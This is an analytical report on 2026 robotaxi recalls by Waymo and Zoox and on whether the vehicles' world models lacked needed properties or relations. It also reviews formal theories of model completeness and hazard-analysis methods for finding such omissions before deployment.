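On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio. According to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), which relied on local reporting, the water swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later.

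NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles. In it, Waymo reported that one of its cars, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo described the defect as software that may slow the car for a potentially untraversable flooded lane on higher-speed roads but not stop it, and left the form's space for the cause empty.

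According to this wording, the software had detected the water and had some indication that the car might not get through, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it had no record of the water. A planning fault would fit well. Stopping in a 40 mph lane can cause a rear-end crash, so the planner may have weighted that danger too heavily and the flood too lightly. The restriction to higher-speed roads also supports this explanation, because a property missing from the schema would be missing on slow streets too.

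That last point isn't conclusive. Waymo may have limited the recall to faster roads because a car is more likely to lose control there. WPXI also reports that crews pulled another empty Waymo from high water in San Antonio on 4 April, and that cameras in Austin recorded Waymos driving onto a flooded street and stalling. WPXI doesn't give the speed limits on those streets, but if they were low, the fault was not confined to fast roads.

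The model may also have lacked a property it needed. "Potentially untraversable" could apply to a few centimetres of standing water or to a creek in flood. If the schema had no property for depth or current, both would produce the same record, and driving through slowly would be reasonable if most such water was shallow. But the schema may equally have included depth while the sensors failed to measure it, which would be a sensing problem, so the evidence for a missing property is weak.

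The interim remedy doesn't help to decide between these explanations. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. This reduced the operational design domain without requiring any change to what the software recorded about water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May, according to the letter acknowledging the recall (NHTSA, 2026). The final remedy could be more informative, because an added estimate of water depth would point to an omission from the model, whereas a lower threshold for stopping would point to planning.

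### Freeway construction zones

Between April and June 2026, Waymo dealt with thirteen incidents in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. It reported them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June and covering 3,871 vehicles.

Six incidents took place in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called improved awareness of closures and a better response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

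Waymo told NHTSA that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. If the software recognised the zone but gave priority to avoiding something else, the record held the necessary information and the planner misused it. If the software did not recognise the zone, either the schema had no suitable field or perception left the field empty. Waymo did not say which cause applied to which cars.

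A missing relation would explain the Bay Area incidents. A record can contain every cone and its accurate position but not the fact that together the cones close a lane. A planner using that record would find a gap wide enough for a car and no reason to avoid it. However, Waymo's wording suggests that its software had some way to represent construction zones, since otherwise it could hardly have given them the wrong priority. The incidents would also fit a smaller omission, in which the schema includes "construction zone" as a kind of area but does not link each zone to the particular lanes it closes.

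Elliot Slade, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, was travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when his Waymo drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. He recalled construction signs and lights ahead, and said the car sped up. A planner might well accelerate if its record showed an open, empty lane. It might also accelerate to escape merging traffic it rated a greater hazard, and Slade did describe cars "all over the place".

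The Phoenix incidents probably had another cause. A ramp-closure sign is a familiar kind of object with a fixed meaning, and a car can fail to read it for ordinary reasons such as glare, an unusual design or too few training examples. Because the roadworks were planned, Waymo could also have entered the closures in its maps beforehand.

Waymo first promised only unspecified software improvements and operational changes, then gave more detail in an amended filing that NHTSA received on 2 July. The new software recognises construction zones better, prioritises them more appropriately over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be inside one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in that situation. Waymo improved its identification of planned construction zones and let its remote staff give more help to cars that enter them. It began updating cars on 16 June, started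 to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

These changes address both suspected causes, so we can't tell from them which mattered more. To slow down when the car may be in a construction zone, the software must represent that possibility, but Waymo didn't say whether it added a field for this or already had one. The evidence for a missing relation is weak in the Bay Area incidents and weaker in Phoenix.

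### Zoox and the smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle came upon heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where emergency crews were working and had not put out cones. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed, guided by a remote worker, and the crews placed cones across two of the three lanes.

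NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), lists 105 units. The title is consistent with software that did not represent smoke at all, but also with software that represented smoke and either detected it poorly or responded to it inadequately.

A simpler explanation is that the smoke hid the crews and their equipment from the sensors. In that case, the contents of the world model were incomplete, and the vehicle could have filled them in as soon as the view cleared. The sudden braking fits this explanation, because the vehicle apparently detected something only once it was inside.

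An omission might still have played a part. Autoware's designers exclude smoke from their obstacle points, which is sensible for deciding whether a car can pass through it. At a fire, it matters more that smoke may hide people. A schema could represent smoke as something the car can drive through, or as a cause of poor sensor data, without relating it to the area behind it. Nothing in Zoox's account of the incident shows that its schema was like this, so the evidence for an omission is weak.

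### Closed lanes again

After its June remedy, Waymo still reported eight freeway incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). None caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed a recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

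The halt to freeway trips is the interim remedy. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent one when it announced the recall. The company attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances", which doesn't indicate what the software had recorded.

The problem came back after the June software update, which is some evidence that the model was still missing something. If the update had added everything the software needed to represent a closed lane, there should have been few further incidents. It may have covered only certain arrangements of cones and signs. But the same failures could also occur if detection was still unreliable or the software still ranked the hazards wrongly. The recurrence therefore shows that the repair was insufficient, but not which part of the system needed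 it.

One of the events that California's regulator cited involved no construction. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that a Waymo tried to get around a highway patrol car that was performing a traffic break. In a traffic break, a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to give crews time to clear debris or an accident further on (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*). Hogan hadn't heard of traffic breaks when he first met one in California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway.

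A traffic break is particularly hard to represent as a list of separate objects. The record can correctly describe one police car, with flashing lights and a changing position, and free space on either side of it. It also needs to relate that car to every lane, including the lanes the car isn't occupying. No cone or sign marks the closure, which moves with the car. If the schema had only fixed closures, a planner could easily treat the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake. This is a plausible explanation of the Waymo's behaviour, but it is based only on that behaviour, and the software could also have represented the closure and misjudged it. The evidence is therefore weak, as it is for the other closed-lane incidents.

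### An instruction from an officer who is out of view

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, following a crash on 8 May 2026, over how its cars behave at junctions where police direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' summary of the filing, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

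Suppose that, just before the car moved, its record contained a clear junction and no visible officer. The record would be the same if no officer had ever stood there, but the car should wait if an officer had told it to and go otherwise. This is aliasing, and the missing property is an instruction that stays in force until somebody cancels it.

Waymo's software evidently had some means of responding to an officer's signal, if it stopped because of one. The problem may be where it stored the instruction. An instruction stored as a property of the officer can disappear when the tracker deletes an officer it no longer detects, while one stored as a property of the car's own situation can remain. A schema that allowed only the first would lack something needed at the junction. But the software might also have stored the instruction the second way and cleared it too soon, in which case the schema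 was adequate and a timing rule was at fault.

Taken alone, a crash report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA in May leaves open another possibility, that its car stopped only for cross traffic and did not register any instruction from police. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces the report, which describes a collision in Austin at a junction where police were directing traffic. The exact day is redacted, but this is probably the crash of 8 May. According to the report, the Waymo stopped and then went ahead after the cross traffic had cleared, and a passenger car entered the junction at an officer's direction. The Waymo slowed to yield, and the two cars collided. The report gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph and mentions neither a signal to the Waymo nor a hidden officer. Waymo later said, according to The Straits Times, that the car had followed an officer's directions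 before something obstructed the officer.

Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles were towed. The report also records that the crash happened within the system's operational design domain, so Waymo could not argue that its cars were never meant to handle junctions under police control.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and completed it on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. The company said only that the update improved the response to manual traffic control. The car lost track of an instruction as soon as it lost sight of the person who gave it, which is moderate evidence that something was missing from its model, and stronger evidence than for any other 2026 recall.

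### What software versions can reveal

The list of affected software versions in a recall filing can help distinguish a field missing from the model from a programming error. A missing field would normally affect every version until someone added it, whereas a programming error can be introduced in one release and fixed in a later one.

In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall over how its cars behaved around school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the company described a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September, then drove on before the bus had folded away its stop arm, the sign that means other drivers must wait. The recall covered only software released from 20 August 2025 until just before the 5 November release. By that account, one release introduced the fault and a later one removed it, so a long-standing gap in the schema is an unlikely cause.

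Later events weakened this conclusion. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. So the range of versions in the filing may have been too narrow, and the fault may have been older or more general than Waymo thought.

By contrast, the affected production dates in the flood and construction-zone filings both begin on 17 March 2022. These dates are equally consistent with a property or relation that had been missing for years and with a planner that nobody had tuned for deep water or closed freeway lanes, so they do not raise either grade.

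The cases are also a biased sample. A company has to explain what happened when a car hits something, drags someone or drives into a creek, but an omission that makes cars brake needlessly for empty bags may never lead to a recall. Reported incidents are also few compared with the amount of driving, so an omission can remain in a fleet for a long time before anything reveals it. Waymo alone said in May 2026 that it provided more than half a million trips a week.

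| Case | Suspected omission | Main alternative explanation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | The goal of crossing the road away from a crossing | Unstable classification, discarded history, delayed braking | Strong |
| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | None: the software linked the two sections | Too much trust in the predicted path of the hidden front section | Contrary |
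| Cruise, dragged pedestrian, 2023 | Whether a person is under the car | Wrong type of collision recorded | Weak |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | "Is towed by" | Towing represented but not detected at an unusual angle | Moderate |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | None: the software had a damage score | Wrong score, and a road edge missing from the map | Contrary |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Depth or current of the water | Planner too willing to continue on fast roads | Weak |
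| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | "These cones close this lane" | Zone not recognised, or ranked below other hazards | Weak |
| Zoox, smoke, 2026 | "This smoke may hide people" | Poor smoke detection, or sensors blocked | Weak |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Closures without fixed markers, such as a traffic break | Cause not disclosed | Weak |
| Waymo, police-controlled junction, 2026 | An instruction that remains in force when the officer is hidden | Instruction stored but cleared too soon | Moderate |

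## Can a world model be complete, and when is an omission harmless?

Crash investigations reveal omissions one at a time, usually after something has gone wrong. Designers would rather know in advance that a schema contains everything the vehicle will need. In their white paper, Marko and colleagues argue in four steps that nobody can guarantee this:

1. Anything physically possible can happen on a road.
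2. A specification has to be finite, so designers must leave some things out as irrelevant.
3. Something they left out can therefore turn up and matter, so every division into relevant and irrelevant can fail.
4. The same applies to the world model's properties and relations.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but together they show only that some possible facts will always lie outside the schema, not that any of these facts would change what the vehicle should do. Most facts about a street never do. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, where it has to slow down for people who want to cross, whatever colour their shirts are.

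The third step therefore needs a further premise, that every finite schema leaves out at least one fact that could change the best action. The white paper doesn't defend this premise, and it doesn't follow from finiteness. A schema could have a single field, "best action now", with values such as "brake", "keep going" and "move left", and a planner given the correct value would need nothing else. But nobody knows how to write perception software that always fills this field correctly, because they would have to know which facts about the street determine the best action. This lack of knowledge, rather than the length of the list, is the obstacle to completeness.

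Marko and colleagues call every division of the surroundings "inherently wrong", but about the world model they claim only that nobody can guarantee its completeness. The second claim is weaker and much easier to accept. The schema of a slow shuttle on a fenced route might well contain everything the shuttle will ever need, but the designers could prove this only by ruling out every possible surprise.

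Elsewhere in the white paper, Marko and colleagues set a more practical standard. They would like perception to detect "all and only the elements that impact control decisions", and they define relevant objects as those that may influence the vehicle or that the vehicle may influence. They think designers can identify the relevant surroundings of a motorway with high confidence, though not with certainty. Designers know from the start that some objects are relevant, because they appear in the safety requirements, are common, or have occurred to experts. A list of these objects may still omit rare ones, and Marko and colleagues ask when such a list is "sufficiently complete" but do not answer.

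Even a sufficient list can go out of date. Marko and colleagues mention the arrival of e-scooters, more agile bicycles, new traffic rules, and the face masks pedestrians wore during the Covid-19 pandemic. A claim that a schema is complete should therefore specify a date as well as an operational design domain.

### Damm and Finkbeiner's test

*Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* (Damm and Finkbeiner, 2011) proposes a way to decide when a model includes enough. Damm and Finkbeiner work in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove how a system will behave. They consider an all-encompassing model to be "of philosophical interest only", and ask instead whether a system could do better if its designers modelled one more phenomenon.

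They use "world model" to mean a description that designers analyse before they build the system, whereas a moving vehicle's world model is a record that the vehicle keeps updating. "Formal model" is a clearer name for the designers' version. It is a graph in which each node is a possible state of the world, and each arrow leads to a state that could come next, given what the system does and what happens around it. If the same action and events can lead to more than one state, the model does not specify which will follow.

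The theory uses four more terms:

- The perimeter is the set of real-world phenomena that the formal model includes.
- A disturbance is an event that the system cannot influence, such as a tyre failing.
- A strategy is a rule that chooses the system's next action from everything it has observed so far.
- The objectives are the system's goals in order of priority. With two objectives, a course of events scores 0 if it violates the first, 1 if it meets only the first, and 2 if it meets both.

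Engineers would normally look for a strategy that is guaranteed to meet its objectives. On a road there may be none, because a tyre can burst at the worst possible moment. If every strategy can fail, a ranking based on guarantees puts them all level. Damm and Finkbeiner therefore compare strategies separately for each sequence of disturbances. In their terms, strategy *t* "remorsefreely dominates" strategy *s* under this condition:

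for every sequence of disturbances *d*, and for every course of events *c* that can follow from *d* under *t*, there is a course of events *c′* that can follow from *d* under *s* such that score(*c*) ≥ score(*c′*)

Put more simply, whatever disturbances occur, the worst result of *t* must be at least as good as the worst result of *s*.

Damm and Finkbeiner explain the order of "for every" and "there is" with an aircraft that approaches an airport in dangerous wind shear. Without a wind-shear sensor, the autopilot starts the approach, and whether the aircraft lands or crashes depends on chance. With the sensor, the autopilot breaks off the approach, so the aircraft is certain to be safe but will not land. They want the second strategy to count as better, even though the first sometimes achieves both safety and a landing. Comparing the strategies by their worst results ranks the second higher.

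A refinement of a formal model adds phenomena to the perimeter and so settles some questions that the simpler model left open. Damm and Finkbeiner call a formal model optimal if it has a strategy that dominates all others with the same observations, both in the model itself and in every possible refinement. Anything left out of an optimal model is harmless for the given objectives, because adding it would not lead to a better strategy.

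### Three ways to brake

Their example is a driver assistance system whose first objective is to stay safe and whose second is never to brake. Its three candidate strategies are to never brake, to brake when a warning occurs, and to brake all the time.

The simple model includes obstacles, tyre damage, the warning from a distance sensor and whether the car is safe. When an obstacle appears somewhere ahead, the sensor can give a warning. If the car then brakes, it stays safe unless a tyre fails. If it doesn't brake, it may or may not crash. The model allows both outcomes because it doesn't include lanes and so can't represent whether the obstacle is in the car's path.

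The refined model adds a left and a right lane. The car chooses one at the start and cannot switch later. A warning now occurs only if the obstacle is in the car's lane, and a car that ignores the warning always reaches the unsafe state.

| Strategy | No obstacle | Warning, without lanes in the model | Warning, with lanes in the model | Warning, then tyre damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
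| Brake on warning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always brake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Always brake" does worse than "brake on warning" in both models, because it brakes even on an empty road. Damm and Finkbeiner argue that the simple model can't show whether braking on a warning is better than ignoring it. A car that ignores the warning may crash when it should have braked, and a car that brakes may do so unnecessarily. In the model with lanes, a warning always means real danger, so "brake on warning" dominates. They conclude that lanes are worth adding to the model.

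### Does the example fit the definition?

Damm and Finkbeiner are right that the simple model is inadequate, but the reason they give is wrong. Their definition of dominance compares the worst results of two strategies. After a warning, with sound tyres, the worst result is 0 for "never brake" and 1 for "brake on warning". On an empty road both score 2, and after tyre damage both can score 0. "Brake on warning" therefore dominates "never brake" even in the simple model. Like the autopilot that breaks off its approach, it gives up the chance of a perfect result to avoid a disaster.

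The strategy fails only when the model is refined. In one possible refinement of the simple model, the obstacle that triggers the warning is always in the other lane, so a car that ignores the warning scores 2 and a car that brakes scores 1. In another, the obstacle is always in the car's way, so ignoring the warning scores 0 and braking scores 1. A strategy based only on the warning can't be best in both refinements, so the simple model isn't optimal.

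Damm and Finkbeiner call the model with lanes optimal, but they list the choice of lane among the system's actions, and the car has to choose before the obstacle appears. If the car chooses the left lane and the obstacle appears there, it has to brake and scores 1, when it would have scored 2 in the right lane. The opposite is true if the obstacle appears on the right. No strategy that includes a choice of lane can therefore dominate all the others, so the example works as intended only if the lane is fixed beforehand.

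The formal part of the paper gives both objectives priority two, which must be a misprint, since the text describes safety as the primary one. Taken literally, equal priorities would make a crash no worse than pressing the brake, and "never brake" would be as good a strategy as any other.

These errors are in the example and don't affect the definition of an optimal model. But if two specialists can misjudge three strategies on a two-lane road, designers probably shouldn't rely on intuition to decide which omissions are harmless.

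The same test applies to the concrete block and the empty bag. If the perimeter excludes rigidity and the vehicle can only brake or drive on, neither action is best in every refinement, so the omission can do harm. A model that excludes number plates passes the test as long as no objective depends on them.

The test ignores probability. A single sequence of disturbances is enough to disqualify a model, even if that sequence would occur only once in a billion trips. Huang's formula, which averages the loss over the situations that produce the same record, would give almost no weight to an omission that mattered only in such a rare case. Damm and Finkbeiner open their abstract by asking whether better performance will recover the cost of observing another phenomenon, but their theory does not include that cost. Designers can use the theory to identify an omission that might matter, but they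 then have to estimate how often it would matter and what it would cost to repair.

### Missing sensors and missing phenomena

Damm and Finkbeiner distinguish two reasons a system can lack information about a phenomenon. Either the formal model includes the phenomenon but the system has no sensor for it, or the model omits the phenomenon.

One way to study missing sensors is to group strategies by what they can observe, and ask whether a strategy with few observations can dominate every strategy with more. In the braking example it can, because the car doesn't need to observe the obstacle as long as it receives the warning. A sensor that detected obstacles directly would add nothing.

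When a model omits a phenomenon, designers need a different comparison, between the current model and refinements of it. Designers whose model has no lanes can't use it to judge whether a lane camera would help, because nothing in the model depends on what the camera would report. They first have to add lanes to the model. A vehicle's schema limits its software in the same way.

Damm and Finkbeiner's algorithms determine whether a given strategy dominates the others, whether any strategy does, and whether the model is optimal. In the last two cases, if the answer is yes, they also construct a suitable strategy. The algorithms treat a strategy as an infinite tree that branches at every moment according to what the system might observe and records the action it would take on each branch. From the formal model and the objectives, they build an automaton (a simple abstract machine) that accepts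 only the trees of dominant strategies, and all of them. They then check whether the automaton accepts any tree.

This takes a lot of computation, because the algorithms must compare each strategy with every alternative. Damm and Finkbeiner say only that the work is closer to synthesis, the automatic construction of a strategy, than to ordinary verification. Rakow, whose method also relies on synthesis, is more precise and classifies the problem as "2EXPTIME-complete", which means that in the worst case the computing time can grow like 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. This is 65,536 when n is 4 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6. Many practical problems are easier than the worst case, and Damm and Finkbeiner hoped that newer synthesis techniques would help.

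### Models that are confidently wrong

The theory's most serious limit comes from how it defines a refinement. A refinement can rule out outcomes that the simpler model left open, but it can't introduce outcomes that the simpler model had ruled out. Damm and Finkbeiner assume that the simpler model is "correct" in the sense that it may omit a phenomenon but still allows for the phenomenon's effects.

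Their own model with lanes shows how easily this assumption can fail. In it, a car that ignores a warning always ends up in the unsafe state. If the object in the lane is an empty bag, a car on a real road could drive over it safely, but the model rules out that outcome. A model that included bags would therefore not be a refinement of the model with lanes. With the lane fixed, the model with lanes still passes the test for optimality, and its best strategy is to brake for every bag.

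The simple model fails the test, but it does allow for the bag, because it leaves open what happens to a car that ignores a warning. Damm and Finkbeiner removed that uncertainty when they added lanes, which is partly why the model became optimal. Removing it would be justified if lanes alone determined the outcome.

The Uber software in Tempe similarly treated "other" objects as stationary, which ruled out the movement that brought Elaine Herzberg into the car's path. If its model had left open where such an object might go, it would have represented the missing goal as uncertainty, and the planner could have slowed down in response.

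Designers could avoid the problem by using a model in which any outcome can follow any action, since it would never rule out something that then happens. But every strategy in such a model has a worst result of 0, so the model doesn't help in choosing between them. To get useful advice, designers have to rule out some possibilities, and each time they do, they make an assumption about the world that the theory cannot check.

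### From the world to the vehicle's beliefs

Damm and Finkbeiner use one graph to describe the world, and their strategies depend directly on observations of it. Their theory does not separately represent a vehicle's beliefs, which may be false. Rakow's 2023 report generalises the theory by adding these beliefs. It builds on the framework in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022), where "doxastic" means concerned with belief.

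The framework has two layers, a design-time world and the vehicle's beliefs. The design-time world is a formal model of the roads and traffic the designers have in mind, and it counts as the truth in the analysis. A belief is a set of worlds that the vehicle's software treats as possible, each with a past, a present and possible futures. The designers decide in advance which beliefs the vehicle can form, including which objects and relations they can contain, so the set of possible beliefs serves as a schema. A rule turns the vehicle's observations and built-in knowledge into its current belief, and the vehicle takes an action that is best according to that belief.

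Rakow illustrates this with two cars on a small grid. The automated car's goal is to turn across the path of an oncoming car, but avoiding a collision has priority. A fast oncoming car will be out of the way in time, but if the oncoming car is slow, the automated car should drive straight on. The automated car can't measure the other's speed or position, but it has a built-in rule that fast cars are red and slow cars are blue. However, its colour sensor swaps red and blue unless the other car is less than two squares away.

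The automated car therefore starts with a false belief about the other car's speed. This does no harm, because the automated car has to move forward one square before it can turn, and by then the sensor is working correctly. If the sensor always swapped the colours and the automated car trusted it, the car would turn in front of slow cars and wait for fast ones. Rakow also describes a version in which the car is always wrong about the colour but still decides correctly, because in the worlds it treats as possible, the red cars are the ones to wait for.

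Rakow then defines relevance. A combination of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs is relevant if it meets two conditions:

1. With this combination, the vehicle can form beliefs that let it do as well as it could if it observed the whole design-time world.
2. No smaller combination would be enough.

There may be several such combinations. Suppose a vehicle has to work out its average acceleration and can record its position, its speed and the time. If rain disturbs the position measurements, the vehicle needs speed and time but not position. If the vehicle knows that it won't rain, position and time would also be enough, and it wouldn't need to record its speed.

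So it may be impossible to say whether the schema needs a given property without considering what else the vehicle records and knows. A vehicle that worked only in a quarry, where every small object on the ground is a rock, could do without a field for rigidity. If it moved to a city street with the same schema, the omission would become dangerous.

Whether an omission is harmless also depends on the vehicle's goals. At the pedestrian crossing, the car has to slow down however many people want to cross. But if it is also meant to save time, the number matters, because a large group may take so long that a detour would be quicker. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any artificial agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model has to become more accurate as the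 agent performs better or takes on more complex goals. The theorem is about the accuracy of predictions rather than lists of properties, but it suggests that an omission that is harmless in a lane-keeping system may not be harmless in a robotaxi.

### What the design-time world presupposes

Rakow's method can test a schema only against the design-time world, which somebody has to build first. Rakow suggests deriving it from databases of traffic scenarios and catalogues of tests. If none of these contains a traffic break, in which one weaving patrol car closes every lane, the design-time world won't contain one either. A schema that can't relate the patrol car to the lanes it isn't occupying would then pass the analysis.

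If the same people wrote the schema and the database, or both were built from the same list of labels, an omission would probably appear in both, and comparing them couldn't reveal it. A design-time world is a more useful check if its authors worked independently and included far more detail than the vehicle will record.

Rakow accepts that no model will match reality and leaves the differences to be handled in later stages of design. The framework also omits beliefs about other people's beliefs, on the grounds that safety-critical systems usually rely on cautious assumptions instead. It therefore can't represent "the other driver thinks I am going to wait", which human drivers often consider at a narrow junction.

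Within these limits, the method could help designers detect when a schema is too small for the situations they already know about, or work out whether extra knowledge could replace a sensor. Rakow intends it for early design, when the models are still simple and abstract. Neither Rakow nor Damm and Finkbeiner apply their algorithms to the software of a real vehicle, and a street scene would be far larger than their examples. Ten objects with twenty yes-or-no properties each can be in about 10⁶⁰ states. Designers would have to simplify the scene heavily before analysing it, and they would have to decide without the method's help which properties and relations are irrelevant.

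## How can designers find missing properties and relations before deployment?

Designers can test whether an omission is harmless only once someone has thought of the missing property or relation. To find candidates, they can describe the road systematically and compare that description with the schema, or question each field of the schema in turn. They can also use records of past driving to estimate how much they have not yet seen.

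### Describing a junction layer by layer

Engineers use the six-layer model to sort everything on and around a road when they write test scenarios. It comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) extended it to cities in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*.

Suppose a police officer stands in the middle of a crossroads and waves cars through a red light. Roadworks block part of one arm, and the sun is low. The table sorts the items in this scene into the six layers and adds a question about how each one affects something else.

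| Layer | At this junction | Question | Relation it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, stop lines, traffic lights | Which lanes does each light control? | "controls" |
| 2. Roadside structures | A bus shelter on the corner | Whom does it hide, and from whom? | "hides" |
| 3. Temporary modifications | Cones on one arm | Which lanes do the cones close? | "closes" |
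| 4. Dynamic objects | Cars, a cyclist, the officer | Does anyone here direct the others? | "directs" |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Low sun | Which lights are hard to read? | "obscures" |
| 6. Digital information | The light's current colour, red | What could make this red not apply? | "overrides" |

Scholtes and colleagues place a police officer on Layer 4 as a pedestrian, and they treat the fact that the officer is regulating traffic as an optional annotation. A designer who copied only the basic entries into a schema would record the officer only as a pedestrian. The vehicle would then wait at a red light while the officer waved it on, and it could drive into cross traffic on a green light when the officer had raised a hand to stop it.

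Designers can find the missing relation by asking the last question in the table, which concerns the light's authority rather than its colour. If they also asked how long the officer's signal lasts, they would identify the standing instruction that Waymo's software may have lacked in its crash at a police-controlled junction.

One of the model's guidelines is that items on any layer can influence any other layer. For example, traffic may become so dense that cars use the hard shoulder, which changes the layout of the road. Designers could apply this guideline routinely by asking, for each of the six layers, whether anything on it changes the meaning of anything on each of the other five. That makes 30 questions per junction, plus those about items on the same layer, such as a car and its trailer.

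Scholtes and colleagues deliberately leave such questions to the user. They want an objective description of what is physically observable, without goals, values or norms, and they take the meaning of signs and signals from traffic law. They also exclude anything that depends on a particular vehicle, such as what is hidden from it or how well its tyres grip. These choices make sense for a shared description of test scenarios, but a vehicle's planner needs many of the excluded facts.

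An ontology defines kinds of things and the relations that can hold between them, in a form that software can check. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2022) took a first step towards one in *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, which defines scenarios, events and activities as classes with attributes and relationships. They planned to add logical rules later. A rule such as "every moving trailer is towed by something" would flag a record with a moving trailer and no towing vehicle. Designers can also check whether their schema can record each relation in an ontology.

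This comparison can reveal only what the ontology's creators thought worth including. De Gelder and colleagues require a scenario to contain all relevant events, but accept that "relevant" is subjective. Shakeri (2024) points out in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that standards also differ, since some might list the type of asphalt and others might omit it as too detailed. Shakeri's formal definition gives each attribute a value at a particular time and place, which suits "road type" or "pedestrian present" better than a relation between two particular objects.

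### Questioning each field

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team takes each flow through a plant's pipes and uses guide words such as "more", "less", "none" and "reverse" to ask what would happen if it differed from the intended flow. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapt this method to vehicle perception by applying ten guide words to the world model at the point where perception passes it to decision-making. For each deviation, the team records the hazard, situation, consequences, likely causes and any new safety requirement.

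Molloy and McDermid's guide words mainly help designers find wrong values. "No" means that perception missed something, "other than" that it assigned the wrong class, and "late" that it identified an object too late for the vehicle to act safely. They added "intermittent", which fits the software's changing classifications of Elaine Herzberg before Uber's crash in Tempe. They also use that crash to illustrate "late", saying that the software identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but the NTSB found that it never classified her as a pedestrian.

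To find an omission, the team has to ask what could change on the road that should make the vehicle act differently but would leave this field the same. The table applies adapted guide words to Autoware's object message in this way.

| Field | Guide word | Question | Possible omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | As well as | What if the object has a second role? | A pedestrian who is directing traffic |
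| Orientation | Reverse | What if a vehicle moves backwards without driving itself? | "Is towed by" |
| Position and speed | Part of | What if two objects move as one? | Two people carrying a pane of glass |
| Shape | Other than | What if something of the same shape were made of another material? | Rigidity |
| Identifier | No | What if the object disappears but its effect remains? | An instruction that stays in force |

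These questions are easy to write when one already knows the answers. A team that had never seen a pickup towed backwards might apply "reverse" and think only of a car backing out of a driveway.

The number of questions also grows quickly. The message has eight fields, so ten guide words produce 80 questions about a single object. Eight of its labels are kinds of object, which can form 36 pairs, counting pairs of the same kind, and each pair might move as one. Molloy and McDermid warn of a "combinatorial explosion". They suggest choosing a suitable level of detail and noting when a guide word repeats an earlier result. A team short of time will probably drop the pairs that seem odd, and could miss an important one.

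System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the vehicle's actions instead. The team asks when each action would be dangerous, then works back to the information the software would need to avoid the danger. At the crossroads, "enter the junction" is dangerous if an officer has told the vehicle to wait, so the software needs information about standing instructions, even if the schema has no field for them. STPA is a more direct way to find a missing field, although the team still has to think of the officer. Molloy and McDermid see merit in STPA for a whole vehicle, but for perception they prefer a method based on the flow of information.

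There are few published counts of the gaps found by guide words or STPA. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) gives the closest figures, but for a different method. Statistical tests picked out scenes that might help explain perception errors, and experts then searched those scenes for new "triggering conditions", the safety standard ISO 21448's term for circumstances that can set off hazardous behaviour.

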